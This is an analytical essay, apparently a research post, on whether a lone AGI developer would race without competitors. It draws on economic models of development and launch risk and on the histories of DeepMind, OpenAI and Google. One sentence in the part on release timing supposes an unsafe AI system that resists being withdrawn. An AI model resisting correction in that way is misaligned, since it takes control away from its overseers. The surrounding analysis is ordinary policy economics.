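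Few founders have admitted to hurrying so that AGI arrives in their own lifetime. Musk came closest in July 2025, at the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model. He said he expected AI to turn out well, but that even if it didn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. This was a passing remark, and it could express curiosity as much as fear of death. He didn't say he was building AI faster because of his age, and in September 2026 he endorsed a slower pace.

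MIT Technology Review reported in 2018 that Altman had paid $10,000 to join the waiting list of Nectome, a startup that hoped to preserve people's brains so that someone could later copy their minds onto a computer. He has since invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten years to healthy human life. So he does care about his lifespan, but Retro could also extend it without hurrying AGI. If Retro gave the founder with 24 years left another ten, the formula's acceptable risk would fall from 29% to 22%.

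Having fewer years left doesn't necessarily make someone favour haste. Häggström, who at 58 is close in age to the 55-year-old founder, calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. His view is consistent with the formula, which gives anyone who puts the present risk well above 29% a selfish reason to wait. Age would make founders hurry if they put the risk lower because they believe they are building AGI more safely than anyone else could.

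### How much founders have to lose

Founders are also rich, admired and usually healthy. Bostrom observes that people who are comfortable and secure should want a later launch than people who are old, sick or poor, because they are gambling with a better life. In his simplest timing model this hardly matters, because 1,400 extra years outweigh any difference in how pleasant the next few are. It matters more to someone impatient. With *q*₀ and *q*₁ again measuring how good a year of life is before and after AGI, and with a discount rate of ρ, the threshold becomes

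*P* = [*m*₀ + ρ − (*q*₀/*q*₁)(*m*₁ + ρ)] / (*k* + *m*₀ + ρ).

At a discount rate of 3%, a founder with 24 years left whose life is already as good as AGI could make it should accept a risk of up to 24%. A poor and ill person with the same time left, who expects life after AGI to be ten times better, should accept up to 40%. An average person with 40 years left, who expects life to become twice as good, should accept 26%, slightly more than the founder. On these figures, the founder's wealth cancels out the effect of age.

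Most founders would say that AGI offers them more than extra years of life, and some of what they want from it, such as control, has no obvious upper limit. The desire for money does seem to have a limit, because another billion dollars can't make much difference to the daily life of someone who already has 30 billion. That person may still want more in order to be richer than other billionaires, but this motive again depends on rivals, who need not be in AI. An AGI that made everybody rich would lower a billionaire's standing unless the billionaire controlled it.

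A founder who wants control of AGI, or credit for it, may also be removed by directors or investors long before old age. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, when he was 38, and he returned five days later only after employees protested. If he had not returned, he might have lived another 40 years and watched someone else finish the project. A sole developer's board might feel freer to replace its chief executive, because no competitor could take advantage of the upheaval. A founder who feared that would have a reason to hurry even without a rival.

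## What economic models say a sole developer would do

Economists have built several mathematical models of AI developers who compete under the threat of a shared disaster. In some of these models, a developer without rivals takes no risk at all, while in others it takes almost as much risk as it would in a race. The results differ mostly because the economists make different assumptions about what a developer wants besides winning.

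### Models in which only rivals create danger

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams try to be the first to build AI, and each decides how many safety precautions to take. Precautions lower the chance of a catastrophe but also the team's chance of finishing first. Once one team succeeds, the others stop, so only the winner's precautions matter. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* summarises the results as showing that a team can rationally cut its precautions to win, even when this makes a global disaster likely. Telling the teams more about their position in the race can increase the danger.

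A team with no competitors would finish first no matter how careful it was. It would gain nothing by skipping precautions, so it would take them all.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a similar result with a different model. In it, every developer ends up with a product and competes with the others for a prize. Each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the product more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they destroy everyone. Because the least careful developer sets the risk for all, a more careful one would face the same danger with a weaker product, so in equilibrium they all match the least careful.

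In Polborn's worked example, the risk of catastrophe with *n* developers is

*P* = 1 / [1 + *n*²(1 + *v*/*n*) / ((*n* − 1)α*v*)].

Here *v* is the value of winning divided by the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how strongly the contest favours the more powerful product. The table shows the risk when *v* is 0.1, meaning that everyone considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good.

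| Developers | Risk if power matters moderately (α = 3) | Risk if power is nearly decisive (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

The danger is greatest with two developers. With ten, a slightly more powerful product hardly improves any one developer's chance of winning, so each has less reason to take risks.

A sole developer takes no risk because it would win the prize with any product, however weak. In Polborn's model, it has no other use for a powerful product, such as curing patients, answering a scientific question or selling to customers who would pay more for something better. Both models can show how rivalry adds danger, but they can't test whether a developer would hurry without rivals, because they leave out every reason it might have to do so.

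### How far to go before stopping

In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a sole developer has a reason to continue because better technology earns more money even without a rival. But further development also risks a disaster that would permanently end all profits. This risk comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so it disappears once every firm has stopped. A firm that stops can't restart, but it keeps earning from what it has already built.

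Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3% from then on, with a 2% risk of disaster during the month. The firm should continue, because it can expect to gain about 1% of the value of its business. Later the gain may fall to 1% while the risk rises to 4%, and by then it should have stopped. If *g* is the proportional rate at which further development raises profits, and λ is the hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes, the firm should stop as soon as

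*g* ≤ λ.

Under this rule, an impatient owner would stop developing at the same point as a patient one, because the firm collects profits during development as well as afterwards.

A rival's progress lowers the firm's profits, but Fudenberg and Koh assume that it never lowers *g*, the proportional gain from another step, and may raise it. The last firm to stop therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a firm whose rival never started. This sets a minimum for how far two competing firms will go.

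There is also a ceiling on how far two competing firms will go. A firm is most tempted to pull ahead when it is level with its rival and believes the rival will stay where it is. The ceiling is the point at which even a firm in that position would rather stop, because the lead is no longer worth the danger. If one firm stops there, the other sees it and stops too. Each can predict this, so neither goes further.

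### A rival that makes little difference

Fudenberg and Koh work through several examples with invented numbers. In one, a firm with technology *x*, whose rival has technology *y*, earns a profit whose logarithm is

*A*(1 − e^(−*x*)) − *C*(1 − e^(−*y*)) + *B*(1 − e^(−*x*))(1 − e^(−*y*)).

*A* is the value of the firm's own progress, *C* is the harm from the rival's progress, and *B* is how much the rival's progress adds to the value of the firm's own. Each further step is worth less than the one before. The proportional gain from going further is

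*g* = e^(−*x*)[*A* + *B*(1 − e^(−*y*))].

If *A* is 2, *B* is 0.5 and the hazard is a constant 0.2, a firm whose rival never started has *y* = 0 and stops when 2e^(−*x*) = 0.2, which gives *x* = ln 10, or about 2.30. For two firms that are level, *y* equals *x* and the ceiling is about 2.51.

In this example, removing the rival shortens development by at most 8% and lowers the chance of a disaster along the way from 39% to 37%, so the sole developer takes nearly all of the risk for its own reasons.

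The formula for *g* no longer contains *C*. If a rival takes the same proportion of a firm's profits whatever the firm does, it gives the firm no reason to go further, even if it takes most of them. So a chief executive may be right that competition is ruining the company, but that doesn't show that competition is making it take more risks. Competition does that only if the rival's presence makes another step worth proportionally more.

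### A rival that makes a large difference

In another of their examples, firms compete for shares of a prize. The prize a firm can win grows with its own technology at a rate β, and its share of that prize is

e^(γ*x*) / (e^(γ*x*) + e^(γ*y*)).

γ measures how strongly a firm's market share depends on its lead. At zero, the firms split the market equally whatever they do, while at a high value a firm with a small lead captures most of it. For two level firms, *g* is β + γ/2.

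With β at 0.3, γ at 1 and a hazard that starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, the ceiling is about 3.47, the solution to 0.8 = 0.2e^(0.4*x*). A firm whose rival never started would stop at about 1.91, which is 45% sooner. This is probably the full effect, not just an upper limit, because Fudenberg and Koh find that when one firm has the role of stopping first, both firms reach the ceiling unless γ is above about 1.8.

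They call the firm with the stalled rival a monopolist, but it isn't quite a sole developer. The rival still sells its original product and starts with half the market, so the firm can win customers by improving its own product. A developer with no rival already has every customer. Market share therefore drops out of its calculation, *g* equals β, and it stops developing where 0.3 = 0.2e^(0.4*x*), at an *x* of about 1.01. By that comparison, removing the rival shortens development by 71%.

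| Steepness of the contest (γ) | No rival at all | Rival that never got started | Ceiling for two active rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 1.95 | 2.53 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.91 | 3.47 |
| 1.5 | 1.01 | 1.75 | 4.15 |

At γ = 1, the chance of a disaster before development stops is 22% with no rival, 44% with a stalled rival and 78% at the ceiling.

The distinction doesn't matter in the earlier example, where *g* is the same whether the rival is stalled or absent. It matters greatly in an example from a July draft by Fudenberg and Koh, about two manufacturers whose technology lowers their costs. With one set of numbers, the floor is 0.51 and the ceiling 0.59, but this small gap doesn't measure the full effect of having a rival, because the floor again includes a stalled rival that is still selling. With the same demand, costs and hazard, a manufacturer that had the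 market to itself would not develop the technology at all, because its profit margin is already so wide that lower costs would raise its profits by too little to justify the danger.

The effect of competition depends on how much a small lead is worth. If customers always use the best AI model and ignore the second best, a sole developer would stop much earlier than competing developers would. If several good models can share the market, the difference is smaller. The examples don't show which case is closer to the AI industry, and the answer could differ between ordinary sales and military power.

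### Replacing the rival with a motive

The firms in these examples want only profit, but the same arithmetic applies to anything a developer values. *A* could also include the value a founder places on progress apart from profit, whether for the cures, the knowledge or the fame, though Fudenberg and Koh don't use it this way.

In the first example, a sole developer with *A* at 2 stops at 2.30. Raising *A* to about 2.46 moves the stopping point to 2.51, the original ceiling for two rivals, so a motive that made progress 23% more valuable would fully replace the missing competitor. A rival also makes less difference when developers care more about progress itself. If both rivals had this stronger motive, their ceiling would rise to 2.68, and removing one of them would shorten development by at most 6%.

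Making up for the absence of a rival takes far more motivation in the contest for market share. A developer with no rival would reach the old ceiling of 3.47 only if its own reasons for going further were nearly three times as strong, with a β of 0.8 instead of 0.3.

A sense of mission would also increase the harm a developer sees in a disaster. The firms lose only their own future profits, whereas someone who wants to save lives would also care about the people killed. If those deaths mattered as much to the developer as the loss of everything it had built, the harm from a disaster would double and the rule would become *g* ≤ 2λ. In the first example, a sole developer with *A* at 2 would then stop at 1.61 instead of 2.30. It would need an *A* of 4 to reach 2.30.

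Curiosity and the desire for fame add to *A* without adding similar concern for the victims. By this reasoning, a curious or ambitious sole developer would go further than an equally enthusiastic one who wanted to help people. Most founders presumably have a mix of these motives, so the balance between them could matter as much as their total strength.

These results don't show how fast a developer would work. Fudenberg and Koh assume that every firm advances at the same constant speed until it stops, and they examine only how far it goes. If AGI required a technology level of 1 in their contest for market share, a sole developer would build it on the same day as two rivals would. If it required a level of 2, the sole developer would never build it. In this model, removing competition could therefore prevent AGI but not delay it, although a real developer would probably slow down before stopping.

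### Dangers that remain and rivals that can't see each other

The results change if development leaves a lasting danger behind. Suppose that each level of technology brings a permanent yearly risk of disaster, which continues after everyone has stopped. Stopping then protects a firm only from the additional risk of going further. With *r* now standing for the rate at which firms discount future profits, Fudenberg and Koh show that the rule becomes

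*g* ≤ λ′ / (*r* + λ),

where λ′ is how quickly the hazard rises as technology advances. If the hazard is high but constant, λ′ is zero and the firm never stops. In the first example, with its constant hazard of 0.2, even a sole developer would go on for ever. It would already be living with the danger, so another step would cost it nothing.

This result counts against the expectation that a monopoly would be cautious, but it depends on the danger staying constant. A developer that thinks the next model will be much more dangerous than the present one still has a reason to stop.

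Rivals may also be slow to notice that a competitor has stopped, in which case the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the hazard is 1 and the gain from further development is only 0.5, so a sole developer would stop at once. But two rivals could race until disaster struck if each took more than 15 units of time, on average, to notice that the other had stopped. If they did, removing one rival would reduce the chance of disaster from certainty to zero.

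Finally, they consider a rival that may be "crazy", meaning that it will never stop, whatever happens. In the same example, if news of a stop takes two units of time to arrive, two sensible firms will always race to disaster when each thinks the chance that the other is sensible is below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, they might stop together or race for ever, depending on what each expects the other to do.

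A developer with a strong enough motive to build AGI regardless of rivals would behave exactly like the "crazy" firm in these economic models. It would carry on when a profit-seeking firm would have stopped, and its competitors might then carry on because of it. Asking each company why it was hurrying would then be misleading. Nearly all of them could truthfully blame competition, even though the race would continue only because one founder would have gone ahead alone.

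### When a sole developer would launch

Tan studies the decision to launch AGI rather than how far to develop it. In the simplest version, two developers are equally careful, so neither has a reason to launch just to keep a worse one from doing so. *V*, *I* and *D* are again the prize, the cost of deployment and each developer's loss in a catastrophe. With π now standing for the chance that AGI is safe, *V* must be at least

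- *I*/π for a developer in a race to launch;
- [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π for a developer with no rival to launch;
- [*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*]/π for a planner who counts both developers' losses to approve a launch.

The first line omits *D* because a developer in a race would suffer the same catastrophe whether it led or followed. Only a sole developer can avoid the catastrophe by holding back.

Tan sets the chance of safety after *t* years of safety research at π = 1 − e^(−*kt*). If *V* is 100, *I* is 10 and *k* is 0.2 a year, this formula converts the thresholds into waiting times.

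| Loss from catastrophe (*D*) | Earliest launch in a race | Earliest launch with no rival | Earliest launch a planner would approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 years | 6.0 years | 8.6 years |
| 500 | 0.5 years | 9.5 years | 12.5 years |
| 1,000 | 0.5 years | 12.5 years | 15.7 years |

The developers in the race launch when the risk of catastrophe is still 90%. Removing the rival closes most of the gap between them and the planner, but not all of it, because a sole developer still ignores other people's losses. The planner counts only the two developers' losses, and would wait much longer if it also counted those of the rest of humanity.

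The sole developer's times are also only break-even points. At six years, in the first row, launching is worth exactly nothing to it, so it would do better to wait. Tan leaves the best launch date for future work, but the same figures give one. If the developer discounts the future at a rate of ρ a year, it should launch when the risk has fallen to

*P* = ρ(*V* − *I*) / [(*V* + *D*)(*k* + ρ)].

With *D* at 200, the developer launches after 14 years at a risk of 6% if ρ is 5% a year, and after 9.5 years at a risk of 15% if ρ is 20%. A founder who is impatient for cures, money or fame would therefore launch several years earlier. But no founder, however impatient, would launch before six years, because until then they would rather have no AGI than launch.

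With *D* at 200, a sole developer would launch after half a year only if the value it placed on AGI, *V*, were 1,900 instead of 100. Its own motives would have to be 19 times as strong to make up for the absence of a rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's first example, a 23% increase was enough.

The two results differ so much mainly because Tan assumes that whoever launches first gets the whole prize. If the loser received a share, the rivals would rush less. With a 90% chance of safety and *D* at 200, giving the loser 40% of the prize would make two rivals as cautious as the planner. We should therefore expect competition to cause most of the haste if we think AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, but give more weight to the developers' own motives if we expect AGI to be an ordinary business with several successful firms.

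### Choosing between speed and safety

In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms choose how fast to develop AGI by dividing limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the risk of disaster, but it delays AGI and reduces a firm's chance of reaching it first.

The main result is that fragmentation, which means splitting the same total resources among more firms, makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more likely to be disastrous. As an illustration, suppose an industry has 1,000 researchers. A single firm might put 400 of them on speed and 600 on safety. If the researchers were split among five firms, each might put 130 of its 200 on speed, for a total of 650. The industry would speed up without hiring anyone, but only 350 researchers would be working on safety.

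The three economists began the project with questions about market structure, including "Should there be one firm?", according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work. Their results suggest that one firm would be better, at least for safety. If the pattern continues down to a single firm, that firm would be slower and safer than any group of competitors with the same resources.

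This appears to conflict with Polborn's earlier finding that two developers are worse than ten. The results differ because restrictions in the earlier model only weaken the product, with no budget to divide between safety and speed, while in the later model every researcher who works on safety is unavailable to speed up development. A sole developer is the safest case in the earlier model and probably in the later one, so the disagreement matters more for a government deciding whether to allow a third or fourth company than for a world without competition.

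Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to benefit from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris, explains that a disaster would affect them whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate" and hope to win. A sole developer that expected AGI to do it more harm than good could avoid the harm by not building it. A sole developer that kept going would have to believe that AGI was worth the risk, or want something that the economists had left out.

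In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because they can do more work on both speed and safety. A monopoly that only inherited its competitors' researchers would be slower than the competitors were together, but one that also attracted a lot of new money might not be. The model can't show which would happen, because it keeps total resources fixed when the number of firms changes. In reality, competition may be one reason investors provide so much money.

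UChicago Harris reports that the economists also give firms a simple motive, which is the enormous value of being first to achieve AGI. A developer without rivals would gain nothing from beating other companies, but having AGI would still be valuable, so it would still have a reason to assign researchers to speeding up development. However, the more it values AGI, the more it has to lose from a disastrous one, so a stronger motive would also give it more reason to work on safety.

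### Waiting for someone else to go first

Competition can also delay the release of AI. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study firms that can release a system now or test it privately and decide later. Early release wins a larger market share, which can cause a race, but it also reveals to everyone whether the technology is safe. If two firms' systems are very similar and private tests are unreliable, each may prefer to wait and learn from the other's release. Sometimes neither releases anything, although their combined profits would be higher if both did.

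Under some conditions, a sole developer might release its system sooner than two competitors would, because it can't wait for a rival to find out whether such a system is safe. This assumes that the developer can withdraw an unsafe system after the first failure, which would be impossible if the failure killed everyone or the system resisted.

Choi and colleagues also compare when a monopolist would release its system with when release would be best for society. The company ignores its customers' gains and any harm it won't have to pay for. Its timing is best for society only if customers' gains are as large relative to its earnings as the harm it doesn't pay for is relative to the harm it does pay for. If customers gain half as much as the company earns, for instance, the unpaid harm must be half as large as the paid harm. A catastrophe could do thousands of times more damage than any company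 could pay for. In that case, a monopolist that cared only about profit would release its system too early, even without competitors.

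## How AI labs behaved when rivals were few, and who paid

No AI lab has ever been a sole developer, but some have worked for years with few rivals. DeepMind had almost none when it started in 2010. OpenAI had few when it began building much larger language models in 2019. Google had some of the best chatbots in the world before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If mission, curiosity and ambition are enough to make a lab hurry, these labs should have shown signs of it in those years.

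### DeepMind before Google bought it

Hassabis first mentioned DeepMind in public at a San Francisco conference in August 2010. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis's real aim there was to get a minute with Peter Thiel, the investor who funded the event. Thiel already wanted AGI soon. The year before, he had said his biggest fear for the future was that the Singularity, the runaway improvement of machines that some people expect to follow AGI, would take too long. He thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline, a reason for speed that applies even without a rival. DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel.

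In a Stanford interview that McDowell (2026) introduces, Hassabis recalls that DeepMind's founders took no salaries. They wanted a program to learn Pong, a 1970s video game, from only the 20,000 pixels on the screen. For months it lost every game 21–0. The money was running out, and Hassabis wondered whether they had started ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, and soon it was winning games.

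Working on AGI brought little respect at the time. Legg told TIME that many people found the idea "completely bonkers", and that he used to bring it up to see how they reacted. So DeepMind is good evidence that people will pursue AGI without a competitor, but weaker evidence that they will do it quickly. Hassabis says that if the company had failed he "would have found some way to be doing this in academia or wherever". He was describing persistence rather than speed, since a university group would probably have had even less computing power.

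The founders wanted to go faster than their money allowed. *Book review*, a post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, says Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream, and that a shortage of funds led to the sale to Google. Hodson, however, says DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to pay for its research by designing games. On either account, giving up some independence for Google's computers fits Hassabis's wish to move quickly.

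By then rivals were appearing. Facebook had also held talks about buying DeepMind, and Google had its own neural network group, Google Brain. In 2017, three years after the sale, DeepMind lost £282 million, about 140 times what it had raised at the start. Google could easily afford this, but it might have felt less need to own such a lab if no other company had wanted one.

### OpenAI from GPT-2 to GPT-4

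In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text by predicting the next word. The table compares it with later models from OpenAI and Google. The number of parameters, the adjustable values in a neural network, is a rough measure of the network's size.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Announced | Open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | February 2019 | November 2019 |
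| Meena | Google | 2.6 billion | January 2020 | Never |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | May 2020 | November 2021 |
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | May 2021 | August 2022, in a restricted form |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | April 2022 | 2023 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Undisclosed | March 2023 | March 2023 |

OpenAI's GPT-3 came 15 months after GPT-2 and was more than 100 times the size. Few other labs were trying anything similar in 2019. *What the AI Insiders Knew (and When They Knew It)* (Andrews, 2026) argues that the evidence for building bigger models was public for years while most of the industry dismissed it.

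The emails OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015 and 2016 are full of worry about Google and DeepMind, which supports the view that OpenAI was racing Google all along, but that worry doesn't explain why OpenAI sped up when it did. In November 2017, Brockman still thought that more money wouldn't help. Sixteen months later, OpenAI (2019) announced that it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned" and would need billions of dollars. Google and DeepMind were rivals on both dates. OpenAI said it changed its plans because the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power. It had about 100 employees and no commercial products, so it wasn't defending a market either.

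OpenAI's publishing record is also hard to reconcile with a desperate race. In 2020 it described how it had built GPT-3 and released research on how performance improves with model size, both useful to Google. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it kept even the model's size secret and cited competition as one reason. This suggests that OpenAI worried much less about being copied in 2020 than in 2023, though the earlier papers don't prove that it felt safe, since open publication also helps a lab recruit scientists.

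OpenAI delayed the release of models it had already trained. It initially kept the full GPT-2 from the public, saying that people could use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It finished training GPT-4 by August 2022 and announced it about seven months later, after safety testing. This resembles the fast development and later pause that Bostrom's model often recommends. But OpenAI may still have been racing to build AGI, since it delayed only the release.

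Rivals affected the releases more clearly. The New York Times reported in early 2023 that OpenAI had rushed out ChatGPT, using an older model, because its leaders feared that another company's chatbot would appear first. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February 2023, a month before OpenAI announced the model. Yet in April, when no competitor had matched GPT-4, Altman said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. This suggests that OpenAI didn't always go as fast as possible, though a shortage of chips or ideas could explain the delay as well as caution could.

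Competition explains the timing of ChatGPT's release better than it explains the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3. OpenAI seems to have made that jump mostly because it believed larger models would work.

### Google's unreleased chatbots

Google had technology similar to OpenAI's and more money. Around 2018 an engineer named Daniel De Freitas started a chatbot called Meena as a side project. The team wanted to release it in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, Google's leaders refused because Meena didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

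Noam Shazeer then joined the project. He had helped invent the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's leading chatbots. The team gave Meena more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. De Freitas and Shazeer told colleagues that chatbots like theirs would revolutionise search, and asked for a public demonstration. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, personally asked them to stay but wouldn't promise a release, and they left in late 2021 to found a chatbot company.

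Google had refused to release a chatbot for about three years when ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. In the following weeks, Pichai and Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, still told employees that the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. But ChatGPT had reportedly set off a "code red" inside Google, and on 6 February, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard (Fortune, 2023). Google said it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect, and Bard's first previews contained factual errors.

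Google's pace of development is harder to judge. In remarks quoted in Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*, the Google co-founder says the company "messed up". He says that after publishing the transformer in 2017, it didn't take the idea seriously enough or invest enough in computing power, and that it was "too scared" to release chatbots because they "say dumb things". He may be exaggerating how much Google neglected development, since it was designing its own AI chips by 2016 and announced PaLM, a model three times the size of GPT-3, seven months before ChatGPT came out. But PaLM came almost two years after GPT-3, when Google could see that somebody else had made large models work.

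Google's leaders believed in AGI. Hodson reports that Larry Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company. Pichai said on the Cheeky Pint podcast that the founders were probably "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI was coming, and that Hassabis, Dean, Sutskever and Amodei had all been at Google at one point. Yet by Brin's account, Google didn't hurry when it had few rivals, despite its belief, talent and money. This seriously weakens the case that a sense of mission would be enough to develop AGI quickly.

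One answer is that the people who believed in AGI didn't control the budget. Pichai has run Google since 2015, and Page and Brin gave up their executive posts at its parent company in 2019. A sole developer whose founder still controlled the spending might behave more like OpenAI.

### Why a profitable company gains less from an invention

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist has less reason to invent than a newcomer does. If an invention replaces the monopolist's existing product, the monopolist gains only the difference between the new profit and the old. Economists call this the replacement effect.

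Suppose a search company earns 100 a year. A chatbot would bring in 120 a year and cost 50 a year to develop and run, but everyone who used it would stop using the search engine. If a newcomer launched a chatbot first, the search company's profit would fall to 10. It could then launch its own chatbot and take half of the new market, which would raise its earnings to 70 before the chatbot's cost.

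| Who decides | Earnings without launching | Earnings after launching | Gain before the cost of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, with no competing chatbot | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Search company, with no rival | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| Search company, after a newcomer launches | 10 | 70 | 60 |

The newcomer should launch a chatbot. The search company should wait until the newcomer arrives, then launch its own immediately. Competition makes the search company much poorer but triples its gain from the chatbot, because it has already lost most of the profit it was protecting by waiting.

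This fits Google quite well. Pichai says that Google immediately used transformers to improve its search engine, and that they produced some of the biggest improvements in search quality in that period. Those improvements didn't replace anything that made money. Google was slow only with the product that might have kept people away from its search pages and the ads on them.

But the replacement effect explains Google's caution only if its executives expected chatbots to displace search. In the example, the search company would launch without a rival if the chatbot took less than 70% of its existing profit. There is little evidence that in 2020 anyone in charge at Google expected such a large loss. De Freitas and Shazeer predicted a revolution in search, but the executives who turned them down talked about safety and fairness.

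Fear of embarrassment also helps explain why Google held back LaMDA, its conversational language model. In 2016 Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into praising Hitler. In Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, names public relations and the memory of Tay as the main obstacles. Alphabet had revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022, so losing even 2% of its sales to a scandal would have cost it more than $5 billion a year, while OpenAI had hardly any sales to lose. Pichai also says the version of LaMDA he saw was too toxic to release, a reason that would apply to a company of any size.

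ChatGPT threatened Google, but it also showed how many people wanted to talk to a chatbot. Nobody had known this before, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have expected it either, though Pichai thinks that OpenAI may have had an earlier hint from selling its models to programmers. A sole developer could have made the same discovery through a small public release, and might then have spent more. So competition and proof of demand together produced Google's turnaround in early 2023, and it is difficult to say how much either would have done alone.

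The replacement effect hardly applied to OpenAI in 2019, because it had no profits to replace, but it would apply today. If every other developer closed, OpenAI would still have hundreds of millions of customers, and a better model would largely replace one they were already paying for. Managers who cared only about profit would then have less reason to hurry than a new company would. This is one way removing all rivals now differs from removing them from the start.

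A founder who wants to cure diseases is less affected. AGI's cures would mostly add to existing medicine rather than replace something the founder already had, so the founder would count their whole benefit. A mission-led founder might therefore keep working hard when an ordinary monopolist would slow down, if the founder could still pay for the work.

### What the founders could not pay for themselves

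An AI lab with a sense of mission still needs money for computers. Similarly, before 1949 Teller had enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb but no budget to develop it.

OpenAI started as a nonprofit that would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In March 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company, in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in and the nonprofit would keep anything beyond that. That July it accepted $1 billion from Microsoft (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*). By October, Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, was calling that sum petty cash compared with what OpenAI would need. In a talk published by the Stanford Technology Ventures Program (2024), a speaker said that staying a nonprofit would have been better in some ways, but that large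 neural networks "need the compute, end of story".

Microsoft invested in OpenAI because it was worried about rivals. In June 2019 its technology chief, Kevin Scott, emailed Bill Gates and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, about OpenAI. Confino (2024) reports that competitors' progress in AI had made Scott "very, very worried" and that he feared Microsoft was falling far behind. Nadella replied that the email explained "why I want us to do this", according to the court copy of the exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019). Microsoft announced the investment less than six weeks later.

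There is little reason to doubt these messages, because they were private and written by people deciding how to spend the money. They complicate the case that OpenAI acted independently of competition. Its researchers may have wanted to scale up because they thought it would work, but the company that paid for much of the scaling was afraid of Google. If Google had done no AI research, OpenAI would have had the same motive but possibly much less computing power.

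Costs have grown enormously since then. Dubach's *Do Not Disturb My Circles* collects estimates of about $78 million for training GPT-4, $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra and more than $500 million for Orion, a later OpenAI model. Pichai says that Google's total capital spending has risen from $30 billion a year to about $180 billion. Much of that serves search, video and cloud customers, but he cites it as proof that Google takes the progress of AI seriously. OpenAI spends about $50 billion a year on computing power, many thousands of times what DeepMind raised in 2010.

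Few founders could pay such bills for long, however strongly they believed in AGI, but a rich parent company could. The sale to Google gave DeepMind a parent that "prints cash", as Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) puts it, while OpenAI and Anthropic still have to keep raising money. But Google was already rich in 2017, when Brin says it spent too little on computing power. It didn't yet see the need to spend more.

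Hassabis told the Stanford audience that he would have preferred to build AGI in a research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and that it might then have arrived ten years later. He blames the commercial race on chatbots, which turned AI into something that companies could improve with engineering and money. He expects AGI in about 2030, so by his rough guess it would have come about 18 years after ChatGPT instead of eight. Part of the delay would have been deliberate, because scientists would have checked each step before taking the next.

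### Whether investors would back a sole developer

A sole developer would offer investors larger potential profits, because it wouldn't have to share customers or cut prices. OpenAI's history somewhat supports the idea that this makes money easier to raise. In May 2025, Altman proposed dropping the company's cap on profits and wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as though there might be "one dominant AGI effort". Investors who expect a monopoly may accept a limit on their returns that they would refuse from one of several competitors.

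On the other hand, investors in a sole developer could afford to wait. Suppose AGI would bring them a prize worth *V* and would cost *C* to build today. Computing gets cheaper, so the cost falls by 30% a year, and investors want a return of 5% a year. Investing now is worth *V* − *C*. Waiting a year is worth (*V* − 0.7*C*)/1.05 today. Waiting is better if

*V* < 7*C*.

If there is a rival with a 20% chance of taking the whole prize during that year, and investing now would prevent this, waiting is worth only 0.8(*V* − 0.7*C*)/1.05. Waiting is then better only if *V* is less than about 2*C*.

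Suppose AGI would cost $100 billion to build today but only $49 billion in two years. If it would be worth $400 billion to a monopolist, the monopolist's investors should wait the two years. If there were two rivals, investors in either one should pay for it now, even though competition would cut the prize to $200 billion.

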